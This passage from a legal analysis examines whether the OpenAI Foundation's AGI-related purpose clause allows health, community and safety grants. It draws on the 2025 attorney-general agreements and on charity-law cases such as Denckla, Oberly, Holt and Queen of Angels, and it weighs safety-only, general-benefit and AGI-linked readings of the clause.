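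The agreements give outsiders very little. Paragraph 23 applies the California terms only to the parties, OpenAI and the attorney general, who acts for the people of California. A rejected applicant or an unhappy donor almost certainly could not sue to enforce paragraph 6. But the agreement doesn't take away rights that outsiders already had. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that Marc Toberoff, Elon Musk's lawyer, complained the day after the deal closed that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". It was for a court to decide whether the conduct was unlawful, but Toberoff was right that a deal between OpenAI and a state does not settle anyone else's claims.

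Paragraph 23 also prevents the memorandum from determining either side's rights over "any other transaction", which includes a grant the Foundation makes in 2026. California could challenge such a grant without breaking its promise, and the Foundation could defend it without having conceded anything about what its purpose allows.

The attorneys general did not object to health grants in the agreements, but that does not establish that such grants are lawful. Only a court could give a binding interpretation of the purpose clause, and neither attorney general claimed to interpret it.

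The attorneys general's failure to object is some evidence of what they thought. OpenAI had said in December 2024 that under its original plan the nonprofit would pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". It announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits in September 2025, seven weeks before the agreements. Both offices therefore had time to object to broad philanthropy in principle, or to demand a minimum for AI safety. They used their leverage on control of the company, the handling of dangerous models and the size of the nonprofit's stake. They most likely did not regard health grants as a serious problem, and they may also have thought that a fight over grants could wait.

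The evidence is weaker for the community grants than for medicine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) dates the first awards to 3 December, more than a month after the deal closed. When they settled their terms, the attorneys general may have known about the fund but not that it would support a food bank.

A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent charity. Their precedent, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Such a transfer would have changed who chooses the grants, and perhaps which ones they choose, but it would not by itself have settled what OpenAI's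 purpose covers.

### What the attorneys general have said about the money

Jennings came closest to commenting on medical grants when she announced the Delaware statement. She said the reforms would help the technology benefit humanity, for example by "accelerating advances in scientific and medical research" and improving access to information for underserved communities.

Her remark helps the Foundation because she is the official who represents its beneficiaries, and she described medical progress as a way for AI to benefit humanity. That fits the AGI-linked reading well and the safety-only reading poorly. But she was talking about the technology, not grants. A drug company that uses OpenAI's models to find a treatment would fit her description even if the Foundation spent nothing. The remark would support a grant for AI-designed Alzheimer's drugs much better than a grant for a freezer.

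Jennings also said that OpenAI had committed to use "this technology and this corporation's resources to benefit the public". This wording is broader, and it gives some support to the general-benefit reading because it mentions the corporation's resources separately from its technology. But it was a loose summary in a press release, and in the same sentence she said that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

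Her department's press release describes her aim as making sure that the public safety mission had primacy, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC". This contrasts safety with the company's profits. The release doesn't compare safety with medicine or community work, so it is a poor basis for claiming that AI safety must get the largest share of the grants.

Bonta's public statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), is less detailed. It lists what the state had secured, including that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that "safety will be prioritized". Bonta would have had less reason to list these separately if he thought the purpose was only safety. But the phrasing of a press statement is weak evidence, and he did not say what the intended purpose was.

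The two attorneys general had been blunter the month before the agreements. After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, they told OpenAI's board, in a letter that Obsolete quoted, that ensuring AI's safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". They clearly consider safety part of the charitable purpose, but the letter concerned the company's products and doesn't establish that the Foundation may fund only safety.

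Not For Private Gain's term-by-term review of the agreements, published in September 2026, records no objection by either attorney general's office to any of the Foundation's grants. The review also notes that nothing about the officials' meetings with OpenAI is public, so they may have raised concerns in private. It judges the Foundation's announced grant areas, which include curing diseases and supporting communities, to be aligned with the directors' duties to the mission. This is a notable concession, since most of the people who wrote the review had campaigned against the restructuring. However, the review gives no detailed argument for this judgment, which covers broad areas of work, not individual grants.

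## When does a charity's stated purpose rule out a good cause?

The 2025 agreements left the meaning of the Foundation's purpose clause to general charity law. Under that law, a charity may not spend money on a cause outside its stated purposes, even if the cause is better than its own. Deciding which causes fall outside those purposes is difficult. Judges have been strict when a charity with a narrow purpose wanted to give up its main activity, but lenient when the purpose was broad or the new work only supplemented the old.

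The leading cases are more useful for judging extreme situations than those in between. They include disputes over a foundation that split in two, a medical college that wanted to teach a different kind of medicine, and a hospital that wanted to become a group of clinics. None of them was about a routine grant.

### Two routes to the same limit

Corporate law and trust law each offer a way to challenge a grant outside a charity's purpose. Under corporate law, a corporation may pursue only the purposes in its certificate, and anything beyond them is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". This limit rarely matters for businesses now, because most companies' certificates allow any lawful activity, but it still matters for charities, whose certificates have to be narrower. A court can forbid an ultra vires act, and directors who approve one may also breach their duties to the charity.

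In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that an outright gift to a charitable corporation creates no trust in the technical sense. The corporation must use the money "solely for its corporate purposes". The court accepted that a charity's assets are trust funds "in a loose sense", but it looked to the certificate and bylaws for the extent of that trust. If a donor instead gives $1 million on the express condition that it fund malaria research, the charity must spend it on malaria research, even if its certificate allows other causes.

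In an ordinary trust, a trustee must use the property for the people or purposes that the giver named. Under the charitable trust doctrine, California courts treat a charitable corporation's property in much the same way, and they find the terms of the trust in the corporation's articles, the usual name in California for a certificate of incorporation. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the California Court of Appeal said, quoting an earlier case, that all the assets of a corporation organised solely for charity are "impressed with a charitable trust" because of the purposes it has declared. This applies even if the donors didn't say how the charity should use their gifts. Because the rule covers "all the assets", it presumably applies to shares and investment gains as well as donations.

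A charity that abandons its trust can lose all its property. In *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Soc.*, a trial court found that a society of Los Angeles pioneers held its property for charitable purposes and had repudiated that trust. The California Supreme Court, with Carter (1953) dissenting, upheld an order making the Historical Society of Southern California trustee of all the society's property.

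Delaware prefers to apply corporate law to charitable corporations, for reasons its Supreme Court gave in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The state's attorney general had argued that charitable trusts and charitable corporations exist for the same purpose, so the same strict rules should apply to both. The court disagreed. It reasoned that founders choose between the "strict and unyielding" principles of trust law and the "far more flexible and adaptable" law of corporations, and that judges should respect that choice.

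Much of trust law's strictness concerns how trustees behave rather than what they fund. For example, trust law almost entirely bans a trustee from doing business with the trust, while corporate law lets a director do business with the corporation if the terms are fair. Under both bodies of law, the causes a charity may support depend on its purpose clause.

### Broad purposes leave judges little to enforce

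William H. Donner endowed the foundation in *Denckla*. Its certificate required it to spend its money only on charitable, benevolent, scientific and educational activities that would "promote the well-being of mankind and the alleviation of human suffering". It then listed particular powers, starting with medical research. The drafters added that nothing in the list was meant to limit the general purpose.

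After Donner died in 1953, the foundation's members disagreed about what it should fund. By 1960 they had agreed in principle to divide it. The directors gave about $25 million, roughly 55 percent of its assets, to a new foundation that Donner's descendants controlled. Katherine Denckla, one of Donner's adopted daughters, sued, arguing that the directors were trustees and that trustees may not hand their responsibilities to someone else.

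The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the grant. It found that the foundation existed to give its money away for human welfare, and that endowing another charity with almost identical purposes was one way to do that. Denckla also objected to the size of the grant, but the court called this "at most a question of degree" and left it to the directors. The clause was so broad that it is hard to think of a genuine charity the foundation could not have supported.

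The purpose clause in *Oberly* was almost as wide. Fred M. Kirby set up a foundation in 1931 "exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes". His grandson, also called Fred, secretly made his own wife and four children members of the foundation, and together they voted his three siblings off the board. Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit and also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation exchanged its shares in Alleghany, a company that the younger Fred ran, for shares in American Express.

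The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Fred's control and the share exchange, but made clear that it did not admire his conduct. It noted that the foundation's annual giving had grown from $200,000 to $8 million under his management. His siblings had lost their seats, but the foundation's charitable work had not suffered.

The court gave a test for when the people running a charity have exceeded their authority. Because a charity exists for a limited purpose, they have a "special duty" to pursue its goals and protect its property. If they put that property at risk, or do something that is a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goals, they go beyond what the certificate allows, and the act is ultra vires. Otherwise, judges may not second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face. Delaware judges still rely on the case. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) cited it for the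 attorney general's duty to protect a charity's beneficiaries, in a dispute about when a foundation had elected its only director.

It is unclear how the threat test would apply to a grant. Suppose a $200 million foundation for the blind gives $10,000 to a sailing club for sighted teenagers. The gift hardly threatens the foundation's goals, so on a literal reading of *Oberly* the directors might be allowed to make it. But *Denckla* requires a charity to use its property "solely" for its purposes, with no exception for small sums. The court in *Oberly* cited *Denckla* in support of its own test and did not suggest that it was relaxing the earlier rule.

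The two cases are probably consistent because they deal with different kinds of decision. When directors choose new members or exchange one set of shares for another, there is no recipient to compare with the purpose clause, so a judge has to ask whether the decision endangers the charity's work. When they make a grant, the judge can compare the recipient with the clause directly. On this view, the gift to the sailing club would be ultra vires however small it was. Neither case required a ruling on this point, because neither foundation's purpose clause excluded much.

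### Narrow purposes and abandoned activities

The courts have been much less accommodating when a charity's founders named a particular activity. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles college whose purpose was to "conduct an osteopathic medical and surgical college". Osteopathy is a branch of medicine that emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and treatment by manipulation. In 1961 the college's trustees decided to drop the word "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school.

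The change was modest by most standards, since the college would have kept training doctors and osteopaths in California already held the same licence as other physicians. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop it. The state's attorney general had reviewed the plan and concluded that it would not harm the public interest.

The California Supreme Court held that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charitable trust, it wrote, "is not fulfilled merely by applying the assets in the public interest". A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would be equally good. The decision is another reason not to give too much weight to the attorneys general's silence about the OpenAI Foundation's health grants, because an attorney general can be content with a use of charitable money that the charity's purpose does not allow.

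The majority of the trustees argued from the wording of their articles, which also provided for teaching "all branches of learning" connected with health, and this plainly included conventional medicine. The court read those words in light of the main purpose. The college could teach conventional medicine as far as this was useful in training osteopaths, but the broad phrase didn't allow it to become a different sort of college.

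*Holt* was a ruling on the pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case before trial. The court decided that the three trustees had a valid claim if their allegations were true. It left for trial the factual question of whether the new teaching would depart from osteopathy.

*Queen of Angels* went further, because the parties agreed on the facts. The Queen of Angels Hospital was a Catholic charity in Los Angeles that had run a hospital since 1927. Its articles listed several purposes:

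- to run a hospital in Los Angeles and provide medical treatment "of every kind and character";
- to perform and support acts of Christian charity, "particularly among the sick and ailing", and to house and care for poor people who were sick, old or infirm;
- to educate nurses and medical students.

A further paragraph required the charity to spend the hospital's revenue on improving the hospital and expanding its charitable, religious and educational work.

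In 1971 the charity leased the hospital to a company for 25 years, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year, rising later to $1 million. The charity planned to spend a substantial part of the rent on free clinics in poor areas of the city. Its lawyers pointed out that treating the poor was both medical treatment and an act of Christian charity, and that the articles allowed both.

The California Court of Appeal assumed that the clinics would be a good use of charitable money, and it agreed that the charity could spend some of its assets on things other than a hospital. "It certainly can and has," the judges wrote. But they held that the charity could not stop doing the main thing its founders had organised it to do. If it stopped running the hospital, its assets would have to go to whichever successor its articles named.

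The judges relied first on the articles. The charity's name described a hospital, each listed purpose seemed to assume one, and the articles did not mention clinics. The judges then looked at the charity's history. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, described itself as a hospital to the tax authorities, and asked the public for donations to a hospital. The charity already had a clinic, but it had operated inside the hospital and used the hospital's resources.

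The objection was to closing the hospital in order to open the clinics, so the charity could probably have opened them if it had kept running the hospital and paid for the clinics out of the surplus.

The judges also stopped a payment that looks more like an ordinary grant. The charity had agreed to pay $200 a month for every nun over 70 in the religious order that had staffed the hospital, at an initial cost of $309,600 a year. Many of these nuns might never have worked there. The payments were supposed to settle a $16 million claim for the nuns' past work, and the court rejected them because it found no reasonable basis for that claim. The court did not have to decide whether the charity could have supported retired nuns as an act of Christian charity.

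Almost thirty years after the Los Angeles lease, a New York case involved a similar plan to give up a hospital and fund clinics. A trial judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is not the state's highest court, decided *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* in 1999. The hospital's purposes were to run a hospital in New York City for acute illness, plastic surgery and diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, together with a postgraduate school and research. Its board wanted to sell its Manhattan buildings to a cancer centre and a property developer for $41 million, close the hospital and use the money for outpatient centres in Harlem and Brooklyn.

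Under New York law, a charity that wants to sell substantially all of its assets must convince a court that the terms are fair and that the sale will further its purposes. The board of Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital (MEETH) failed to do so. According to Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000), the judge required the hospital to consider every offer and choose the one that best reflected its charitable mission. According to LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a summary for law students, a board may sell a charity's assets to pay for a new mission only as a last resort, after carefully considering the alternatives, and not because the land has become valuable.

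The hospital's directors had weakened their own position. An appraiser had valued the buildings at $46 million to $55 million. The hospital's financial adviser would earn 1 percent of the value of any deal but nothing extra without one. The New York Supreme Court found that the board had voted to sell without any study of the outpatient centres the sale was meant to fund. Two months after first voting to sell, the board described the plan as a return to the hospital's original mission of serving the poor, but realised it would have to amend the certificate. Meanwhile, another hospital group had been interested in keeping the hospital open.

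These failings make the case a poor guide to ordinary grantmaking. A board that had investigated properly and found no way to save the hospital might have won. The New York statute also applies when a charity sells nearly everything it owns, which is very different from giving away a small part of its income.

### When the words do not settle it

Sometimes a charity's purpose clause lists several different aims. The California Supreme Court's *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) concerned Medicine Lodge, a club near Los Angeles that may have been a charity. Its articles listed its purposes in twelve paragraphs, including building boys' character, hiking, friendship among the members and better streets. In 1944 the club bought about thirty acres of land for $4,000. By 1960 it had five members, and the following year it dissolved and gave them the land, by then worth more than $300,000. The attorney general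 sued, arguing that the land belonged to charity.

Several of the club's purposes were charitable, but others were for the members' enjoyment, and the articles gave both kinds equal importance. The California Supreme Court therefore could not tell from the articles alone whether a charitable trust existed, so it looked at what the club had said and done. The club had told donors in its brochures that their contributions were tax-deductible, and it used the motto "Service to Youth" on its cheques and stationery. But it had also spent much of its time on potluck suppers, family campouts and an annual Christmas party, and had refused to take part in a local charity appeal. The court concluded that the dispute needed a trial and took no view on who should win.

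Nobody doubts that the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, which was the question in Medicine Lodge. But California judges use the same kind of evidence to decide which of a charity's purposes is the main one. In *Queen of Angels*, both sides accepted that the charity's conduct mattered as well as its articles of incorporation, and the charity's lawyers called its conduct "virtually controlling". That argument worked against the charity because it had spent 44 years running a hospital.

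Delaware judges give less weight to a charity's history. In *Oberly*, the three siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped that "members of our family down through the generations" would want to manage the foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court dismissed the letter as a legally insignificant expression of hope. The court explained that the letter might have helped resolve an ambiguity in the certificate, but the certificate was unambiguous.

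Courts also differ over how far a charity's fundraising appeals bind it. The California judges in both *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* gave weight to what the charities had told donors. Brody (2004), a specialist in nonprofit law, describes a federal case under North Carolina law about money from the March of Dimes, an annual appeal for polio. The court refused to treat the appeal's publicity as a legal restriction on the gifts, at least while polio patients in the county where the dispute arose were receiving adequate care. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the organisation behind the March of Dimes wanted to pursue its existing objectives more effectively, while the two California charities were preparing to abandon theirs.

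### What decided the cases

| Case | How specific the purpose was | What was to happen to the main activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denckla* | Very broad: human well-being | It would continue in two foundations | Grant upheld |
| *Oberly* | Very broad: five kinds of good work | It would continue | Control and share exchange upheld |
| *Holt* | Narrow: an osteopathic college | The trustees would replace it | Challenge allowed to proceed |
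| *Queen of Angels* | Fairly narrow: a hospital and related charity | The charity would give it up | Plan blocked |
| *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat* | Narrow: a specialist hospital, teaching and research | The board would close it | Sale blocked |
| *Lynch* | Mixed: civic, charitable and social aims | The club had already dissolved | Trial needed |

The charities with broad purposes won and those with narrow purposes lost, but only the narrow ones were trying to abandon their existing work, so the cases can't show which factor mattered more. *Queen of Angels* suggests that abandonment was decisive there, because the judges were willing to let the charity pay for other work as long as the hospital survived. They might not have allowed it to pay for something the articles did not mention in any form, such as an opera company.

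Listing additional purposes helped a charity only when those purposes could be pursued on their own. In the *Denckla* certificate, the general purpose was independent of the list, and the social aims of Medicine Lodge made sense whether or not the club helped any boys. But in *Holt* and *Queen of Angels*, the judges treated the additional purposes as parts of running a college or a hospital.

Small differences in drafting can have large effects. A museum whose purpose is "to run a maritime museum and to promote the arts" could probably give a grant to a school of painting. If its purpose were instead "to run a maritime museum, including related work in the arts", it could probably fund the school only for work on maritime subjects, such as paintings of ships.

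All three of the narrow purposes also described an activity. Anyone can see whether a hospital is open, and a judge can compare an osteopathic college's curriculum with a conventional college's. It is much harder to tell whether a charity has abandoned a purpose that describes a result, such as ending homelessness, because a charity can pursue it in many ways and reasonable people disagree about which of them work. OpenAI's certificate describes a result, so these three cases apply less directly to OpenAI than they would to a hospital.

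The cases don't establish how much of its main activity a charity must keep. If the Los Angeles charity had kept one ward open and spent 95 percent of its money on clinics, it could have claimed it was still running a hospital. A judge would probably have rejected that claim, but nothing in *Queen of Angels* indicates where the limit falls between, say, 40 percent and 95.

### Is obedience a separate duty?

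Directors can spend a charity's money on the wrong cause without being careless or selfish. Suppose the directors of an eye hospital study its future for a year and then vote to turn it into a school for deaf children. They have taken care over the decision, and since none of them gains from it, they have not been disloyal in the usual sense. The argument for a separate duty of obedience is that it covers this situation by also requiring directors to be faithful to the charity's purpose.

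New York has gone furthest in holding charities to their stated purposes. According to LexPlug's summary of the Manhattan hospital case, the duty of obedience required the board to give priority to the hospital's historic mission.

One objection to a duty of obedience is that it is redundant, because loyalty to a charity already means loyalty to its purpose, and the doctrine of ultra vires lets a court stop spending outside that purpose. In *Oberly*, the Delaware Supreme Court reached a similar position by combining this doctrine with the "special duty" to advance a charity's goals. A lawyer could fairly call the result a duty of obedience.

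Katz (2005), in *Let Charitable Directors Direct*, makes a broader objection. The people who run a charity often want different things from its founders or donors, and Katz accepts that this gap is sometimes a failure of accountability. But he argues that trust law should not curb a board's discretion over its charity's mission or over assets donated without restrictions. This comes close to rejecting the reasoning in *Holt*, where the court applied trust principles to a college to limit its trustees' discretion.

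The Manhattan hospital's troubles show why someone might agree with Katz. Inpatient numbers at specialist hospitals were falling, and insurers and the government were paying less for treatment. A duty to preserve a historic mission could oblige directors to keep a failing institution open until its money ran out. But if the duty is weak, donors might give less because a later board could turn their eye hospital into something else, and a board that has lost interest in its mission can usually find a reason to think it out of date.

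The disagreement is partly about what directors would have to obey. If the duty is to follow the purpose clause, it adds little to ultra vires, and Delaware law already contains most of it. If directors must also respect a charity's traditional way of working, the duty is a much heavier burden on a charity with broad purposes and settled habits. In *Denckla*, for example, Donner's foundation had taken over the assets of his earlier charity for cancer research. A strong duty to tradition might have limited it to cancer, even though its certificate covered all human suffering.

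The label makes little practical difference for the OpenAI Foundation, because the agreement with California already requires its directors to further the mission. A director could still argue that a particular grant furthers it.

### Would Delaware or California law apply?

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties and the meaning of its certificate of incorporation, so Delaware law would govern most arguments about whether the Foundation's directors had stayed within its purpose. OpenAI's agreement with California also refers to Delaware law for the directors' duties of loyalty and care.

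California can argue that its own law should govern part of the dispute, because the use of charitable property affects the public as well as the people inside the corporation, and because the state claims authority over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. A judge in San Francisco might therefore use Delaware law to decide whether a director acted properly and California's charitable trust doctrine to decide what should happen to the money. The six cases offer little help in choosing between the two states' laws, because each court applied its own state's law to a charity based or incorporated there.

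Deciding which assets are in California could also be difficult, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth consists of shares in the company, and a share has no physical location.

Applying Delaware law instead of California law would probably not have changed the result in *Queen of Angels*, the strictest case. The charity would still have had to use its property solely for the purposes in its certificate, and closing its only hospital is about as palpable a threat to a hospital charity's goals as one could imagine. It is less certain that *Denckla* would have had the same result in California. The foundation's purposes were broad enough for the grant in either state, but under *Holt* the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations too, so Katherine Denckla's argument that trustees may not delegate their responsibilities would have had a better chance in California.

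The larger difference between Delaware and California is in the evidence courts use to decide a charity's purpose. A charity's certificate might allow it "to advance medicine", but the charity might have spent thirty years running one eye hospital and raising money only for it. If the board now wanted to close the hospital and buy malaria nets, the nets would probably be within the purpose in Delaware, because they advance medicine and the text is clear. A California judge would be more likely to ask whether thirty years of conduct and fundraising had made the eye hospital the charity's main purpose.

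Someone challenging an OpenAI Foundation grant would probably prefer California law because it would allow more evidence of what OpenAI told its early donors and the public. But some of that evidence could help the Foundation. Besides making promises about safety, OpenAI spent years telling people that AI would benefit everyone, and the Foundation's lawyers could quote those statements too.

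## How broadly can the phrase be read?

The AGI-linked reading fits OpenAI's purpose clause better than the other two readings. The safety-only reading leaves several words in the clause without effect, and the general-benefit reading makes the reference to AGI redundant. The weakness of the AGI-linked reading is that almost everything now has some connection to AI, and the clause contains no test of how close the connection must be.

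Most people who have written about OpenAI's purpose were arguing about its restructuring and mentioned grants only in passing. Their remarks are still useful, but a judge would start with the wording of the purpose itself.

### The words one at a time

To "ensure" something is to make certain of it. No charity can make certain that a technology benefits everyone on Earth, especially if a rival may build it first, so a judge would have to read the word as something like "work to bring about". The word still shows that the drafters did not expect AGI to benefit everyone automatically. It also sets a goal without prescribing the means, which leaves the board more room than a verb such as "research" would.

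Some lawyers read "ensure" as mainly protective. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, wrote that OpenAI's purpose "is to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI". But ensuring a benefit takes more than preventing harm. A parent who has to ensure that a child eats well, for example, must provide good food as well as keep poison out of the kitchen.

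The quoted parts of the clause do not define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) notes that experts disagree about what the term means and whether anyone will ever achieve AGI. A judge would probably use the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By OpenAI's account, it had not yet built such a system when the Foundation began making grants. Not For Private Gain (2026) cited an interview in which Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would have something in-house before 2027 that met his own idea of AGI.

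If scientists use a 2026 AI model to design a drug, patients may benefit from AI, but on a strict reading of the phrase they have not benefited from AGI.

The strict reading is probably too narrow. The clause describes a future result, and a charity can prepare for one. For example, a charity set up to ensure that a new railway benefits a valley could train the station staff before anyone lays the track. The clause also gives AI research, not AGI research, as an example of how the nonprofit may pursue its goal, so the drafters evidently thought that work on ordinary AI could serve it. The technology that the clause later mentions distributing could be AGI or AI more generally.

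Preparing for AGI still differs from merely using AI. A grant that helps hospitals collect data for much stronger future models is preparation, but a grant that pays for a clinic's chatbot subscription for a year is harder to describe that way. The difference will matter less once a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI, because spreading the uses of that system would clearly fall within the clause's opening words.

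In the clause, AGI is what benefits humanity. If the Foundation pays for a village well, the villagers benefit from the Foundation, but they benefit from AGI only if spending an AI company's wealth counts as a benefit of AGI. The general-benefit reading depends on counting it as one.

"Benefits" also covers safety and access. A technology that cures cancer and then causes a catastrophe has not benefited humanity overall, so preventing the catastrophe is within the purpose. Widening access is too, because a harmless technology that most people can't afford has not benefited them.

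The phrase "all of humanity" more plausibly describes an overall goal than a test for each grant, just as a charity that exists to rid the world of polio may vaccinate children in a single province. Taken literally, the phrase would disqualify nearly every grant a charity could make, since a school in Ohio does nothing for a farmer in Malawi. AI safety research comes closest to passing, because preventing a global catastrophe helps everyone, and that is a respectable argument for the safety-only reading. But the clause also mentions educational and economic work, which is usually local, so the drafters can't have meant that every grant must reach everyone.

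A grant can therefore fit the purpose even if it helps people in only one country. A whole programme confined to the United States would be harder to defend, because it would be difficult to explain how it served the rest of humanity. OpenAI's lawyers came close to inviting this objection in May 2025, when they told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's activities would "broadly benefit the citizens of California and beyond".

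The word "all" also gives the board a reason to prioritize people who would otherwise miss out on the benefits of AGI, as long as the grants bring them some benefit of AI. Software engineers in San Francisco will probably enjoy those benefits without a charity's help, but people in poor or remote places may not.

Lawyers normally read "including" as introducing examples, not a complete list, so the clause does not exclude medicine just by leaving it out. But the examples help show what kind of work the general phrase covers, and digging a well does not resemble any of them. They all concern AI: research on it, its effects on society, and education, economic and safety work related to it.

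One of the examples is ambiguous in a way that could matter to schools and job-training charities. OpenAI may support "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". The grammar allows "policy" to go with all three adjectives or only with "safety". If it goes with all three, the phrase covers a study of how schools should teach AI but not a class that teaches it. Otherwise, the class counts as an educational initiative. The class might qualify anyway under the words about distributing the technology's "associated benefits". Medical causes have to qualify under those words or the opening phrase.

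### Is the purpose only about safety?

The best argument for the safety-only reading is historical. OpenAI's founders set up a charity because they feared what would happen if a company that answered to shareholders built AGI, not because they wanted to fill a gap in medical funding. The 2023 agreement between OpenAI and its investors added the word "safe" before AGI in its description of the mission.

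In April 2025, Not for Private Gain asked readers to imagine a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that nuclear technology was safe and benefited humanity. In 1943, the nonprofit sells control of the Manhattan Project to a business so that it can pursue other charitable initiatives. The analogy is a strong argument against selling control but a much weaker one against grants, because a nonprofit that kept control of the project and also funded early research into nuclear medicine would have been carrying out its mission.

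Safety arguably also has to come first in time, because people will get little use from the cures AGI finds if it kills or disempowers them. This is a good reason to prioritize safety, but it does not show that safety is the whole purpose, because something can be necessary for reaching a goal without being the goal itself.

The words about benefits are the main obstacle to a pure safety reading. Suppose engineers build a perfectly safe AGI and its owner sells access to a few hundred rich people. On that reading, OpenAI's purpose would have been achieved, although almost nobody had benefited. A defender could fairly reply that AGI is not well governed if only the rich can use it, but this brings access and distribution into the purpose. It is then hard to see why the Foundation could study unequal access but not pay to reduce it.

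The Charter also suggests that the mission is broader than safety. Not For Private Gain lists the Charter's principles as broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation, and argues that they should guide the nonprofit's directors. A separate principle about distributing benefits would be odd if the mission were only about safety.

The 2025 agreements provide another, weaker argument. The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On other issues they must weigh the mission against other interests, so the memorandum's negotiators presumably thought the mission was relevant to matters other than safety.

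### Is any good use of AI money enough?

OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it was capping its investors' profits supports the general-benefit reading. In the announcement, which Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI said its goal was to ensure that "most of the value (monetary or otherwise) we create" would benefit everyone. OpenAI wrote this thirteen months before it put the AGI wording into its certificate, and the two sentences are very similar. If a judge considered outside evidence, this would be some of the best available that OpenAI regarded money as one of the benefits it had to share.

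The sums OpenAI's leaders had in mind also support a broad reading. They spoke of "close to infinite wealth", far more than safety researchers could ever spend. If AGI did most paid work and its owners received most of the income, a charity that gave its share to people who had lost their wages would be carrying out the purpose about as directly as possible. Even Not for Private Gain's letter asked the attorneys general to ensure that profits above the cap went "exclusively and directly to benefit humanity", without limiting them to AI causes.

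On this reading, however, the term "AGI" has no effect. If every good use of AI wealth counts, the Foundation may fund anything charitable, and its purpose is as wide as that of the Donner family's foundation in *Denckla*, which covered all human welfare. A drafter who wanted that result had no reason to mention AGI. Judges try to give every word in a legal document some effect, and they would be reluctant to ignore the most distinctive term in this one.

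The source of a charity's money does not normally define its purpose either. A hospital endowed by a railway magnate exists to treat patients, not to ensure that railways benefit humanity. And if the Foundation sold its shares and bought government bonds, it is unclear whether the interest would still count as a benefit of AGI, or for how long.

Timing is a further problem, because most of the Foundation's wealth reflects what investors expect the company to earn in the future. Sharing the profits of an AGI that already exists would distribute its benefits in a fairly literal sense, but selling shares today to pay for a well mostly distributes money that investors put up in the hope of future earnings.

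A narrower version of the argument still holds. The Foundation could give people money because they had lost their jobs to AI, or because they would otherwise get no share of its gains. This is a form of the AGI-linked reading, because the reason for the payment would be connected to AGI, as well as the source of the money.

### How close must the link to AGI be?

The AGI-linked reading explains why the drafters mentioned AGI as well as education, economics and distribution. Its weakness is that "linked" is vague. AI affects nearly every job, school and hospital, so if a faint connection is enough, this reading allows almost everything that the general-benefit reading does.

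Not For Private Gain raised a similar concern about OpenAI's March 2025 policy submission to the US government. OpenAI had described its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone as it advances, and said it was building AI to help people solve hard problems. The group objected that someone could take this to mean that making useful AI tools was the main way to pursue the mission. On that view, little would distinguish OpenAI from an ordinary AI company.

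A judge who adopted the AGI-linked reading would need to distinguish real links to AGI from superficial ones. The easiest test would be whether the recipient uses AI, but that would admit a tennis club that writes its newsletter with ChatGPT and might exclude a union that helps workers displaced by AI. Asking whether the work is about AI would resolve both cases, but it could exclude a trial of an AI-designed drug, because the trial is about the drug.

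It would be better to ask whether a grant makes AI more likely to benefit people, or helps AI's benefits reach more people. This test stays close to the words "ensure" and "benefits". The directors would need to explain how the grant would do this, and their explanation should be much weaker without AI. The table applies the three tests to some invented grants.

| Grant | Does the recipient use AI? | Is the work about AI? | Does it increase or spread AI's benefits? |
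|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot subscription for a tennis club | Yes | No | Barely |
| Retraining for translators whom AI has replaced | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes, by reducing its costs to them |
| A trial of a malaria drug that AI designed | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| Independent safety tests of new AI models | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Malaria nets | No | No | No |

The third test still leaves room for argument. A lawyer could say that malaria nets help spread AGI's benefits because they keep alive children who may one day use it. A judge would probably reject this argument, because the same reasoning would cover anything that keeps people alive.

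Unrestricted support for a local charity is a harder case. The charity may be the only organisation that people in the area trust to explain AI to them, or it may never mention AI. Whether the support fits the charitable purpose could depend on why the Foundation chose that charity and what it reasonably expected the charity to do.

### How OpenAI interprets its purpose

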